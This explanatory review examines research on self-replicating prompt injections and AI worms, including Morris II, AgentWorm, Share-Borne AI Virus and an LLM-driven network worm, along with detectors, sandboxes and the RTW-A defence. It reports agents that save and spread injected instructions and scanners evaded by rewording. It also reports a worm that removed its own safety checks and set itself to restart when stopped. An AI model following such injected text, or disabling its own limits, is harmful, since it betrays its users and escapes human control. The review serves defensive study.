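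Human review can't stop an attack if the assistant sends emails without showing them to anyone. It also doesn't fully prevent data theft. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) warns that a malicious sender can extract sensitive information from a user's inbox even when the user keeps final control over what the assistant writes.

In the version of their paper published at the ACM CCS security conference in 2025, Cohen and colleagues renamed the worm RAGworm and claimed a much faster spread, with each infected assistant infecting 20 others within the first one to three days. At a success rate of 20% per draft, this would take 33 to 100 drafts a day, even if each went to one new person who used such an assistant. Their result must depend on a higher success rate, very busy mailboxes or emails with many recipients. Small changes in such assumptions can determine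 whether an outbreak dies out or spreads quickly.

### Detecting the copies

A self-replicating prompt has to appear in both the model's input and its output. Cohen and colleagues used this to build a detector called the Virtual Donkey. It uses three standard methods to measure how much text each draft shares with the emails the model received. A small classifier then decides whether to warn the user. The detector doesn't call a language model, so it runs quickly and uses little compute.

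In the main test, the Virtual Donkey caught every infected draft and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. That test was easy to prepare for because the training data contained the same prompt and emails from the same company. The researchers then tried it on three new payloads, 20 new jailbreaks and emails that Hillary Clinton had sent and received as US Secretary of State.

The detector gives each draft a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold, so its results depend on the threshold chosen. The middle columns of the table use the standard threshold. The last column uses the threshold that catches every infected draft in that test.

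| What was in the test | Infected drafts caught | Harmless drafts flagged | Harmless drafts flagged if it must catch every infected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompt and Enron emails | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| New payload: writing like a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| New payload: a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| New payload: advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| New jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
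| Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At the standard threshold, the detector performs well on new payloads and jailbreaks but much worse on a different person's emails, where it misses about 6% of infected drafts and flags one harmless draft in eight. In four of the five new tests, catching every infected draft would mean flagging around half or more of the harmless ones. The headline result of perfect detection with 1.5% false alarms therefore applies to the familiar prompt and is not a good guide to how the detector would perform against a new worm.

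Even at the headline error rates, most of the Virtual Donkey's warnings would be false alarms, because infected emails would be rare. Half of the drafts in the tests were infected. If only 100 in a million were, the detector would catch all 100 but also flag about 15,000 of the 999,900 harmless drafts (1.5%), so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be about a real worm. At the error rates from Clinton's emails, it would miss six of the infected drafts and raise about 123,000 false alarms.

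At a 1.5% false alarm rate, someone who drafts ten emails a day would get about one false alarm a week. Checking a draft takes only a few seconds, but after a year of false alarms, users may dismiss a real one without reading it.

The researchers did not test the detector against attackers who know how it works and adapt their prompts. They describe it as a way to make attacks harder, not as a complete defence. They call self-replicating prompts "polymorphic" because an attacker can write many different ones that do the same job. But unlike a polymorphic virus, Morris II is designed to stay the same in every copy, so a signature taken from one infected email could match exact copies in other mailboxes.

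### From the laboratory to real email systems

Cohen and colleagues tested Morris II only on their own assistant, which used code from a published tutorial, to avoid releasing a worm by accident. This was responsible, but it means their results don't show how the worm would fare against a commercial assistant's filters and permission checks.

Their later work seems to have gone further. According to a summary on the website Starlog, the project's code repository includes an end-to-end demonstration on Gemini Workspace. Such a demonstration can show that an attack is possible on a real product, but it doesn't measure how often it succeeds or how far it spreads.

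*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), which shares two authors with the Morris II paper, demonstrated attacks on Google's own Gemini assistant. In one attack, an email got the assistant to open a web address that revealed the subject of another email in the user's inbox. The paper describes how an attacker could turn this into a worm. The assistant would send the user's contacts to the attacker's server, which would email the same prompt to each of them. The researchers did not test or release such a worm.

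Such a worm would overcome one of the main limits of Morris II, because the attacker could choose the recipients. But it would stop spreading if somebody blocked or seized the attacker's server, which would make the copies. Morris II has no such central point, because each infected assistant makes its own copies.

Google introduced defences after the researchers reported these attacks. Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) quotes the researchers' revised assessment that the defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. The same post argues that nobody can yet block prompt injection as a class, because the weakness is built into current models. Both views can be right, since a company that blocks known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

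In August 2026, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* still described Morris II as evidence that such a worm is feasible, not as a worm seen spreading on public email systems.

### Spread among agents that talk to each other

Two other studies from 2024 used simulations to examine AI agents that exchange messages directly. These agents can pass on an infection much faster than email users because no person has to send a draft.

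In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) first studied applications in which several agents work on a task in sequence. For example, one agent reads a document, another summarises it and a third edits the summary. They placed a malicious prompt in the document. When each agent received only part of the earlier conversation, a prompt that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent. A self-replicating prompt could continue to later agents, but the attack stopped if any agent failed to copy it.

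In one study, GPT-4o was better than the older GPT-3.5 at recognising the prompt and ignoring it. When GPT-4o did follow the prompt, however, it copied the text more completely and carried out the harmful task more accurately. A stronger model can therefore be harder to infect but more effective at carrying out the attack once infected. Newer models in email assistants might likewise either resist a worm or help it spread.

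Lee and Tiwari then simulated groups of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that chatted in random pairs, with one infected agent at the start. The infection spread quickly at first and slowed as fewer uninfected agents remained. It reached every agent after about 5 turns in the group of 10 and about 11 turns in the group of 50.

As with Morris II, the prompt could keep spreading only if the agents kept retrieving it from memory. Each agent retrieved just three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important the model had rated them. Without added text to raise its rating, GPT-4o rated the malicious prompt's importance at an average of 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. When the researchers added text that raised the rating to 10, the infection took over.

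Simple defences did little by themselves. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. When special symbols marked messages from other agents, 76% of attacks still succeeded once the researchers had adapted the prompt. Combining the two methods stopped every attack the researchers tried, but they had written those attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated prompts might get past both.

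*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used an image instead of text. Each agent had a small album of recent images. In each round of chat, the agents formed random pairs, and one agent in each pair chose an image from its album and sent it to the other with a question about it. The researchers had altered one image so that agents would keep choosing it and produce harmful text when they processed it. Ordinary malicious prompts, in text or written into an image, infected no agents in the same simulation.

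Gu and colleagues also calculated when the infection would die out. Let β be the chance that an infected questioner infects its partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round, for example because the image has dropped out of its album. An agent is the questioner in half of the rounds, so early in an outbreak an infected agent infects β/2 others per round on average. It stays infected for an average of 1/γ rounds, so it infects R = β/(2γ) others in total. The infection dies out if β is no greater than 2γ. If β were 0.8 and γ were 0.1, R would be 4.

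Recovery depends on album size because each new image pushes out the oldest one. In one set-up with 256 agents, 88% were producing the harmful text in the 16th round when albums held six images, but only 54% when they held two. With ten images, the figure was 78%, apparently because there were more harmless images to select from. A larger memory can keep a harmful image for longer but also make the agent less likely to select it, the same trade-off as in a large mailbox.

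The paper is best known for simulating a million agents, almost all of which were infected within 32 rounds. To save computing power, Gu and colleagues placed the image in 1,024 agents at the start, although the paper's title and abstract suggest that the outbreak began with one. By their formula, starting with one agent would add about 14 rounds under ideal conditions, so the shortcut makes little difference to the result.

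A more important limitation is that the agents were very similar. Most of the simulations used one model, LLaVA-1.5, and the researchers designed the image for it. They also infected a population in which half of the agents used a different model, but only after designing the image for both. Real email users have many different assistants, and an attacker may not know which. The simulated agents also had little beyond their chat memories, unlike those in *AgentWorm* (2026), which examines infections that persist in agents and spread across a production-scale system.

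## Can such prompts persist and spread among agents with files, memory and tools?

In tests, researchers have got agents to save malicious text in their own files, reload it after a restart and pass it on to other agents, in chains of up to eight hops. There is much less evidence that such text has spread by itself among agents in everyday use.

### When saved text comes back

An infected email reaches the model only when a search retrieves it, perhaps for one draft in five. An agent may also store text that it reads every time, as ChatGPT does with its saved memories. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-independent persistence, because the model receives the text whatever the user asks about. A poisoned memory would reach the model for all five drafts, though the model might still ignore it.

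The text can also do more damage in an agent, because an agent has tools. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own computers, can execute commands, edit files and send messages on more than 50 platforms. It keeps its operating rules in text files. At the start of every session, it loads them into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before anything the user writes. The agent can edit these files itself, so a stranger's message can become a standing instruction:

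1. The agent reads the message, for example in a group chat.
2. The model follows an instruction in the message to save some text in the agent's rules.
3. When the next session starts, the program loads the rules, and the model receives the stranger's text alongside its owner's instructions.
4. Following that text, the agent uses its tools, perhaps to run a command, and sends the same text to other agents.
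5. Another agent reads it, and the cycle can start again.

None of this requires a software bug, since the agent has permission for every step. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, conclude that reading can be more dangerous than writing for an agent. Untrusted text can change an agent's next action as soon as the model reads it, whereas reading a document on an ordinary computer may leak a secret but doesn't usually change what the machine does next. An agent may also save the text and reload it days later, so a filter that examines each conversation separately can miss the connection.

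### A test on real agent software

*AgentWorm*, which first appeared in March 2026, tested such an attack on unmodified copies of OpenClaw. The paper doesn't give the number of copies, which ran on one computer with separate settings. A relay program replaced the chat platforms. The agent software and models were real, but the conversations were artificial and lacked the other messages and human onlookers of a busy channel.

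In one experiment, researchers infected one agent by hand and let it talk to another. The infected agent had up to three attempts to infect the second, each with up to eight turns of conversation. A trial succeeded only if the second agent saved the malicious text in its rules, carried out a harmful instruction after a restart, and passed the text on in reply to an ordinary request. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials.

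| Model | Saved the text | Carried out the harmful instruction | Passed the text on | Did all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Kimi-K2.5 often saved the text but then blocked the harmful instruction, and it passed the text on more often than it carried out the instruction. The paper calls such agents "asymptomatic carriers". An owner who looked only for damage would miss them.

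In each of 90 further trials, the saved text was still in the agent's rules after five restarts, so no agent had removed it on its own. The paper claims that the infection is permanent, but five restarts are too few to prove that.

A single refusal gave limited protection because the infected agent could try again. Repeated attempts raised the success rate from 54% to 78% against DeepSeek-V3.2, but by only 8 percentage points against GLM-5.

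How far the attack travelled depended on what the infected agent sent. The researchers ran 90 longer chains of up to five hops, apparently on Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant model. The last column of the table is calculated from the success rate per hop.

| What the infected agent sent | Success rate across all models | Success rate per hop in longer chains | Chance of three successful hops in a row |
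|---|---|---|---|
| A link to the attacker's web page | 51% | 86% | 64% |
| A recommendation for a malicious add-on | 82% | 96% | 88% |
| The full malicious text | 55% | 74% | 41% |

The web page and the add-on are files, so every victim gets an identical copy. When an agent sends the text itself, a model has to write it out again, and over several hops the instructions turned into vague suggestions. Self-rewriting programs are also prone to copying errors. The web page and add-on versions spread most reliably, but they depend on a page or marketplace listing that somebody can take down.

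The worm succeeded in 69% of trials when the harmful instruction was to collect details about the computer, but in 57% when it was to fetch further commands from the attacker. These results contradict the paper's claim that success doesn't depend on what the harmful instruction is.

The researchers also tried Hermes Agent, a separate program whose scanner checks add-ons for dangerous patterns. The scanner blocked the original attacks every time. After the researchers reworded the attacks, all of them got past the scanner, and 57% of 60 trials succeeded, compared with 91% on OpenClaw. Pattern-matching has the same weakness here as with rewritten malware, though other features of Hermes still slowed the worm.

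The paper calculates that about 95% of 40,000 OpenClaw agents would carry the worm even if all of them ran Kimi-K2.5. This assumes that each infected agent reaches five others in every cycle of interaction and that owners clean up only 5% of infections per cycle. The researchers expect real spread to be slower.

Persistence can keep an outbreak going even with much less contact. If 5% of infections are cleaned up each cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. If an infected agent met one new agent per cycle and infected 40% of those it met, R would be 0.4 × 20 = 8. If it met a new agent only once in ten cycles, R would be 0.8 and the outbreak would die out.

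### Spread between different agent programs

In May 2026, Zha and Wang reported similar attacks on three open-source agent programs, whose names they withheld while the developers worked on fixes. They used real software and their own accounts, with connections to Slack and Telegram. The attack infected a chain of three agents on each program, and another chain of three that crossed from one program to another. Nobody had to do anything after the first message, because the agents' scheduled checks of their task lists reloaded the malicious text.

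The attack succeeded every time with both models tested, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials, and both models were old by then. The paper also says the worm could compromise every reachable agent within minutes if the scheduled checks were frequent, but it reports no timings. The experiment is good evidence that the attack can cross between programs, but not good evidence of how reliably or how fast it does so.

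Zha and Wang also showed that an agent with few permissions could get a more powerful one to run commands for it. Removing permission to send messages stopped the text from spreading but let it persist, while removing permission to write files stopped it from persisting but let it spread. Removing both stopped the attack but also prevented much of the agent's normal work.

### Spread through documents that people share

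An attack can spread through shared documents even when agents don't talk to each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated workplaces and households in which each person had a private assistant. For example, one person's assistant might summarise a report and then write a handover note, which a colleague's assistant would read. The people, tasks and documents were synthetic, but the assistants ran on OpenClaw with real models.

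The main attack relied on an online service run by the attacker. The poisoned document contained instructions for the assistant to remember the attacker's goal and to send any document it wrote to that service, which returned the document with a fresh copy of the prompt. Without the service, the assistants left out or reworded parts of the prompt, and it deteriorated with each hop.

The researchers ran 36 scenarios twice for each model. Each scenario had 3 to 12 assistants and started with one poisoned document. The assistant that read this document counts as the first hop.

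| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Runs that reached a second hop | Runs that reached a fourth hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

Many chains ended only because the scenario ended. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that a chain had a 98% chance of continuing at each hop with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a 71% chance with GPT-5.6 Luna.

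The main limit on the attack was how often clean assistants came across an infected document, which happened in 18% to 55% of their reads, depending on the model. When they read one, they adopted the goal at least 69% of the time.

Larger simulations had 30 assistants and lasted up to 60 time steps. The attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B, with chains of up to eight hops. These runs started with three poisoned documents, although the paper's conclusion gives the impression that there was only one. Assistants infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, so R was above 1 until uninfected assistants became scarce.

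Just over half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most infectious fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because an old document can infect the assistant again.

The attack seems to be more expensive to develop against stronger models. The researchers needed 4,002 test jobs to find a prompt that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped looking for one that worked on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point, about 20% of runs were reaching a second hop. They warn that this doesn't show Grok is immune, since Luna had looked similarly resistant at that stage.

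### Keeping stored text out of the model's context

The easiest defence is to add a warning to the agent's rules. *AgentWorm* found that, with four of its five models, general advice to be careful reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%, while an explicit ban on changing the rules at an outsider's request reduced it to 37%. The ban often failed because the malicious text ended up in the same file, and the model gave both equal authority.

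Warnings worked better in *Mind Viruses* (2026), which studied ideas and goals that agents persuade each other to adopt in open conversation. The ideas could remain in files after an agent's context was gone, but they didn't spread to agents that were explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. Models may recognise this kind of persuasion more easily than an instruction that looks like routine setup.

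OpenClaw also has controls that don't rely on the model's judgement. One restricts the commands the agent can run. Another, a sandbox, runs the agent's tools in a temporary container whose files disappear when the session ends.

| Control | Saved the text | Carried out the harmful instruction | Passed the text on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
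| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands prevented the harm but barely slowed the spread, because agents used a separate tool to edit their files. The sandbox stopped both. The paper doesn't measure how the sandbox affects users, but an agent that can't save malicious changes to its rules presumably can't save useful ones either.

None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files the researchers found on GitHub had the sandbox turned on, and only three of them restricted commands. People who publish their settings may not be typical, and only 14 of the files the researchers collected came from active deployments. Such controls may be unpopular because they take up users' time. One user complained of spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving the agent's commands, and relaxed the setting as a result.

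Zha and Wang propose a defence, RTW-A, that limits when stored text can return to the model. It labels a file as tainted if an outsider's text may have influenced it. The agent can still write to the file, but its contents can't go back into the model's context while the agent is able to take risky actions. The model must therefore finish reading a file before the first tainted write to it. Other software can still check the file if it returns only a limited result, such as whether the format is valid.

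This rule doesn't help with a new message from outside, because the agent has to read it at least once. After the agent reads it, RTW-A treats the model as possibly controlled by the message and blocks risky actions, such as messaging other agents or running commands. It also blocks changes to the agent's core rules while the agent is running and accepts new memories only if they fit a fixed format.

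Zha and Wang prove that, with these rules in place, an attacker's text can't be saved, reloaded and then used to take a risky action. The first rule stops the reload if the text comes from a tainted file, and the block on risky actions stops the final step if the text comes directly from outside. They assume that the system intercepts every relevant read and action and never loses a label. A person can also approve a blocked action, and the proof doesn't cover mistaken approvals.

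In tests on one of the three agent programs, RTW-A blocked every attack that Zha and Wang had demonstrated. They report that normal work continued, but give no measurements of lost functions or delays. RTW-A could considerably restrict an email assistant. After reading a message from outside, the assistant could summarise it but would need approval to send a reply.

A fixed format for memories might also let some attacks through. One goal in *Share-Borne AI Virus* was to make assistants believe that the user prefers Coca-Cola. That claim could fit a field for personal preferences, so the system would have to reject it based on its source. The format would still keep out the longer instruction to copy the prompt, which should stop the false preference from spreading.

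A less restrictive option is to screen each memory before the agent saves it. The same paper tested a classifier that looks for instructions from someone other than the user. It caught every infected memory from the main attack, but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions (about 17%). These were deliberately difficult cases, so the false alarm rate on ordinary memories may be lower.

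### Prompt injection as one stage of an attack

Brodt and colleagues, who include Ben Nassi of the Morris II team, argue that defenders concentrate too much on the moment when malicious text enters the model's context. Their "promptware" account treats this as the first of seven stages:

1. Initial access: the malicious text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to do something it should refuse.
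3. Reconnaissance: the model works out which files, tools and accounts it can use.
4. Persistence: the text stays in a memory or document store.
5. Command and control: the application fetches new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other agents, applications or users.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, spends money or runs code.

An attack can skip stages. For example, it needs persistence only for command and control. This agrees with Zha and Wang's finding that text could spread even when agents couldn't save it.

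None of the 36 attacks in the paper went through more than five stages. Lateral movement appeared in none of the three attacks from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024 and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. Part of this rise may reflect researchers building more ambitious demonstrations as assistants gained memory and tools.

Later barriers make sense until somebody stops models from confusing data with instructions. All seven stages arguably depend on that weakness, so curing it could make the barriers unnecessary. The sandbox results support having them, because the sandbox stopped the worm without making the model any better at recognising malicious text.

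The paper also rates the burden that each defence places on users. It rates regularly resetting an agent's memory as a high burden, because the agent loses useful information, and requiring confirmation for important actions as a medium one. Detecting copied prompts places little burden on users, but developers have to keep updating the detector. These ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements.

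### Worm or repeated prompt injection?

The best reason to call these attacks worms is that each infected agent causes the next infection. In *AgentWorm*, the researchers scripted only the first infection. After that, the agent kept the attack text through restarts, approached other agents and tried again when they refused, and its victims could do the same. *Share-Borne AI Virus* makes a similar argument about its own attack, even though an outside service supplied a clean copy of the prompt. Before the service could do that, the assistant had to remember the goal, write it into an unrelated document and contact the service.

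However, each new infection succeeds only if the model follows the injected prompt. A conventional worm can exploit the same flaw on every vulnerable machine, whereas Kimi-K2.5 resisted at least part of the attack in 60% of trials. In the most reliable versions of the attack, agents pass on a link or recommendation, or get a new copy of the prompt from the attacker's service, instead of copying the full prompt themselves. This looks more like a single prompt injection encountered by many agents than a self-replicating worm.

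"Worm" still seems the better word when agents copy the text over several hops, as in the direct-message version of AgentWorm. The word is also reasonable for the versions that need a server, since conventional worms can download parts of themselves too.

### Evidence from real products and platforms

Some demonstrations have involved commercial products. In September 2025, a researcher at the security company Radware reported a set of flaws in ChatGPT called ZombieAgent. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* explains that malicious text could enter ChatGPT's memory and spread like a worm through a connected inbox. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI fixed the problem in mid-December and Radware published its findings on January 8. Brodt and colleagues also describe AgentHopper,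 a demonstration from December 2025 that spread between AI coding assistants through code repositories.

CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade press report, says that OpenAI found self-replicating prompts during training in June 2026, while using an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to attacks. The prompts spread through emails, files and Slack messages. Making the model repeat the injection was an explicit goal of the training OpenAI describes, so these examples don't show that such prompts arise by accident.

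OpenAI announced the discovery on September 25 and had seen no effects outside simulated tool calls, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). The company plans to train future models against these prompts. That should help with similar attacks, but it may only make new ones harder to find, since researchers attacking GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded after a longer search.

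*Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a study by Riegler and Gautam that found 506 posts containing prompt injections on Moltbook, a live social network for AI agents, within 72 hours. Agents on a public platform can therefore encounter many such prompts. But a few people or scripts could have written all 506 posts, so the number alone isn't evidence that any agent read one and then posted a copy.

Attacks through software packages can also involve prompts and AI tools, but in the attack on Nx users and in QUIETVAULT, ordinary malware sent the prompts, which did not have to copy themselves. To show that text had spread by itself, investigators would have to trace it from one agent's input to its output, and then to a second agent that copied it again.

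## Can a worm that runs its own language model spread through a network?

A worm that runs its own language model has spread through a network in a laboratory. Guan and colleagues released their worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, all set up with security flaws. After a week without human help, it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run. None of the machines had antivirus software, so a defended company network would be a harder target.

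Unlike Morris II and AgentWorm, the Toronto worm attacks ordinary computers, whether or not their owners use AI.

The researchers left much of their method out of the paper they released in June 2026. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) lists what they withheld, including the model's name, the full set of tools and the design of the agent's reasoning. The paper gives readers enough detail to understand roughly how the worm works and check most of the arithmetic, but not enough to rebuild the worm.

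### How the worm shares a model

The worm has to find a machine, break into it and start a copy of itself there. The copy then looks for further targets. The program around the model divides this work into eight stages. It gives the model only the information relevant to the current stage and checks that each stage is complete before starting the next.

The copies also coordinate. Each one reserves a target before attacking it, so that two copies don't attack the same machine. They share any passwords they find, since a password from one machine may work on another.

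The model needs a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, which most machines don't have. Infected machines that have one also run the model for those that don't, much as an AI company's servers do for some other malware. An infected camera, for example, can send a description of what it has found on the network and receive the next step to carry out. If one of the machines running the model goes offline or is overloaded, the requests go to another.

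Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* misleadingly says the model can run "on normal computers". Processors with enough memory to run it are mostly data-centre parts, and Guan and colleagues cite prices of roughly $25,000 to $40,000 for one common type. They estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre graphics processors shipped over four years, most of them large enough for the model, but they don't estimate how many are in ordinary company networks. In the test network, five of the 33 machines (15%) counted as having one, which is probably a far higher share than in a typical office.

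### The test network

The network had 20 Linux servers and workstations, five Linux machines designated as having graphics processors, four Windows servers, and four small devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers gave each machine at least one flaw. Some were published software flaws, including the one WannaCry exploited. Others were common mistakes, such as default passwords or missing login checks, which have no ready-made exploit because they take a different form on each machine.

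The worm started on a single attacker's machine. The paper calls the starting position "zero-knowledge", meaning that the attacker knew nothing about the network's layout or flaws. But the paper's list of machines marks the login details for two of them as "provided", so the worm apparently had some help with those two.

A worm that can edit its own code might produce false records, so besides reading its logs, the researchers inspected the machines directly for running copies and tested whether the worm had administrator control. The controls that confined the experiment were outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them, and the researchers report that it never escaped.

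### What the worm achieved in a week

| Result after seven days | Average of 15 runs | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the machine's flaw | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm gained administrator control | 23.1 | 70% |
| A copy of the worm started on the machine | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper gives the 23.1 machines the worm controlled as 73.8% "of the network", but 23.1 is 70.0% of 33. It is 73.8% of 31.3, so the paper's percentage is apparently a share of only the machines with an identified flaw. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats 73.8% as a share of the whole network.

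The count of identified flaws is the least certain of the three. The worm listed its guesses as free text, and a separate language model judged whether they included the real flaw. The worm could therefore be credited with identifying a flaw even if it wasted time attacking something else on its list.

The Toronto worm reached a seventh generation in two runs, meaning the newest copies were seven copying steps from the original. The average was 5.1 generations. The worm normally copies its code unchanged, so errors don't build up from one copy to the next. Synthetic Cancer had problems at its second generation because a model had to rewrite the whole worm each time.

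The model could not manage even this simpler kind of copying alone, because it kept making mistakes when installing the software that a new copy needs. So the researchers built tools to handle the routine steps and left the model to deal with problems, such as a missing software component. With these tools, the worm started a copy on 88% of the machines it controlled.

### How a worm that usually fails can still spread

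Guan and colleagues report that 44% of individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but their full results list 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. The 44% figure seems to be an average of each machine's success rate, so an easy machine that needed 15 attempts counts as much as a hard one that needed 64.

In two-thirds of the failures after the worm had found the right flaw, it also chose a suitable method but wrote code that didn't work. In another quarter of these failures, it had identified the kind of flaw but not its exact location. The worm did best against flaws in Linux and common network services. It did worse against Windows and against web applications, where it often invented pages that did not exist.

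A machine that survives one attack can still be infected later, because another copy of the worm can try again. A language model's answers vary, so the second copy may choose a different approach or write the same attack without the first copy's mistake. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.44, that is 69% after two attempts and 90% after four.

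The worm averaged two attempts per machine in each run, so the formula's result is very close to the 70% of machines it controlled. The match is partly luck, because the machines differed widely. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts. The final column assumes one success per run, since the worm skips machines it already controls.

| Target | Attempts in all 15 runs | Successes | Success per attempt | Runs in which the worm gained control |
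|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple web application | 15 | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Printer | 22 | 14 | 64% | 93% |
| Linux machine opened with a stolen password | 36 | 10 | 28% | 67% |
| Windows server opened with a stolen password | 40 | 9 | 23% | 60% |
| Employee web portal | 64 | 4 | 6% | 27% |
| Older Java web server | 54 | 1 | 2% | 7% |

Retries mattered most for the machines in the middle of the table. Almost three-quarters of the attempts on the Linux machine failed, but the worm still gained control of it in two-thirds of the runs. Retrying helped much less against the hardest targets. The worm made 222 attempts, more than a fifth of the total, on four web servers and gained control only ten times.

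Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm took control of them in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). For two of the three, it had a document containing published exploit instructions, so the result is better evidence that it can follow instructions than that it can devise an exploit from a description of the flaw. Needing instructions may not limit the worm much, because they can appear very quickly. Somebody published an exploit for one of these flaws before most versions of Linux had a patch.

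A conventional worm could also carry a large library of known exploits. Guan and colleagues argue that it would handle unusual configurations badly, but they report no test of one on the same network. The best evidence for their argument is that once the language model had identified a problem, it succeeded about as often with common mistakes (55%) as with published software flaws (52%). A fixed library would probably do much worse with the common mistakes, because each one requires some investigation.

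### The model ran outside the test network

In the main runs, the worm used a model hosted on a pool of 30 graphics processors outside the test network, shared by all the runs, instead of installing its own. Fifteen simultaneous runs with five processors each would have needed 75, and the researchers had only 30. Each run could make about ten requests at a time, roughly what two to four captured processors could handle.

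According to the paper, the pool may have made the worm faster but did not inflate its success, because a copy that fails to install a model can use one already running elsewhere. This argument is only partly convincing, because the runs stopped after seven days and the worm needed about five days to reach half the network. A slower worm would probably have reached fewer machines by the end.

The researchers tested installation separately on the five machines meant to have graphics processors. They gave the worm the administrator passwords, so it did not have to break in. In 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), it got the model running and started a copy of itself that used the model. It could start an ordinary copy, without its own model, in 30 of the 32 (93.8%). Most of the difference came from problems setting up the software that runs the model, and the researchers expect that better preparation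 would fix many of them. With only 32 attempts, the true success rate for starting a copy that uses the model could plausibly be from about 50% to 80%.

Combining the two experiments gives a rough estimate for the whole process. In the main runs, the worm took control of these five machines about 86% of the time, excluding runs in which a set-up error made one of them impossible to exploit. If 68.8% of the installations then succeeded, the worm would have its model running on about three of the five. The paper does not report how often the worm could break in and install the model in one continuous run, or how far it would spread using only models it had installed itself.

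Guan and colleagues also write that the worm has no single point of failure, because if defenders shut down some copies, the rest can carry on. The main runs did not test this part of the design. In those runs, each request went back from copy to copy until it reached the attacker's first machine, which passed it to the pool. Shutting down that machine would have cut every copy off from the model.

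One run that the researchers left out of their results gives some support to the claim. They had accidentally packed a file of administrator passwords with the worm, and its copies found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again. A single surviving copy can therefore restart an outbreak, at least if it knows the passwords and can still reach a model.

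### When the worm changed its own code

The Toronto worm sometimes edited its own code to remove checks that stopped it, although nobody had told it to. This is almost the opposite of rewriting for disguise, which is meant to leave the code's behavior unchanged. The worm changed what a small part of its code did and left the rest alone, so a signature taken from almost any other part would still match. It also made these edits when something blocked it, not each time it copied itself.

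Synthetic Cancer also lost a safety limit, but through a copying error, whereas the model in the Toronto worm found its safety limit and removed it to complete its task. In both cases, a limit written into the worm's own code was unreliable, so it mattered that the researchers had kept their main controls out of the worm's reach.

The worm did other things that nobody had requested. In two runs, it set up a copy to restart if someone stopped it. On one machine, downloads were failing because the researchers had forgotten to install a security certificate. The worm worked out the cause and found another way to get the software it needed. A fixed script would have failed there unless its author had foreseen the problem.

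The model stayed the same throughout. Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, describes the worm as learning as it spreads, which is true only in the sense that its copies collect notes and passwords and pass them on.

### An easy network to attack

The test network was unusually favourable to the worm. Every machine had an exploitable flaw and could connect to every other machine. The network had no antivirus software, no active firewall and no endpoint detection, which monitors what programs do on each computer. Guan and colleagues disclose these conditions and call the network's layout a worst case.

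The worm's spread probably depends heavily on how many machines are vulnerable. The worm made about 66 attempts per run. If only one machine in ten had a usable flaw and the worm divided its attempts evenly among all machines, fewer than seven attempts would be against vulnerable ones. At a 34% success rate, only about two would succeed in a week. The number might be even lower, because fewer infected machines would make fewer attempts. But a worm that quickly recognised well-protected machines could concentrate on the others, and the experiment doesn't measure how well the worm does this.

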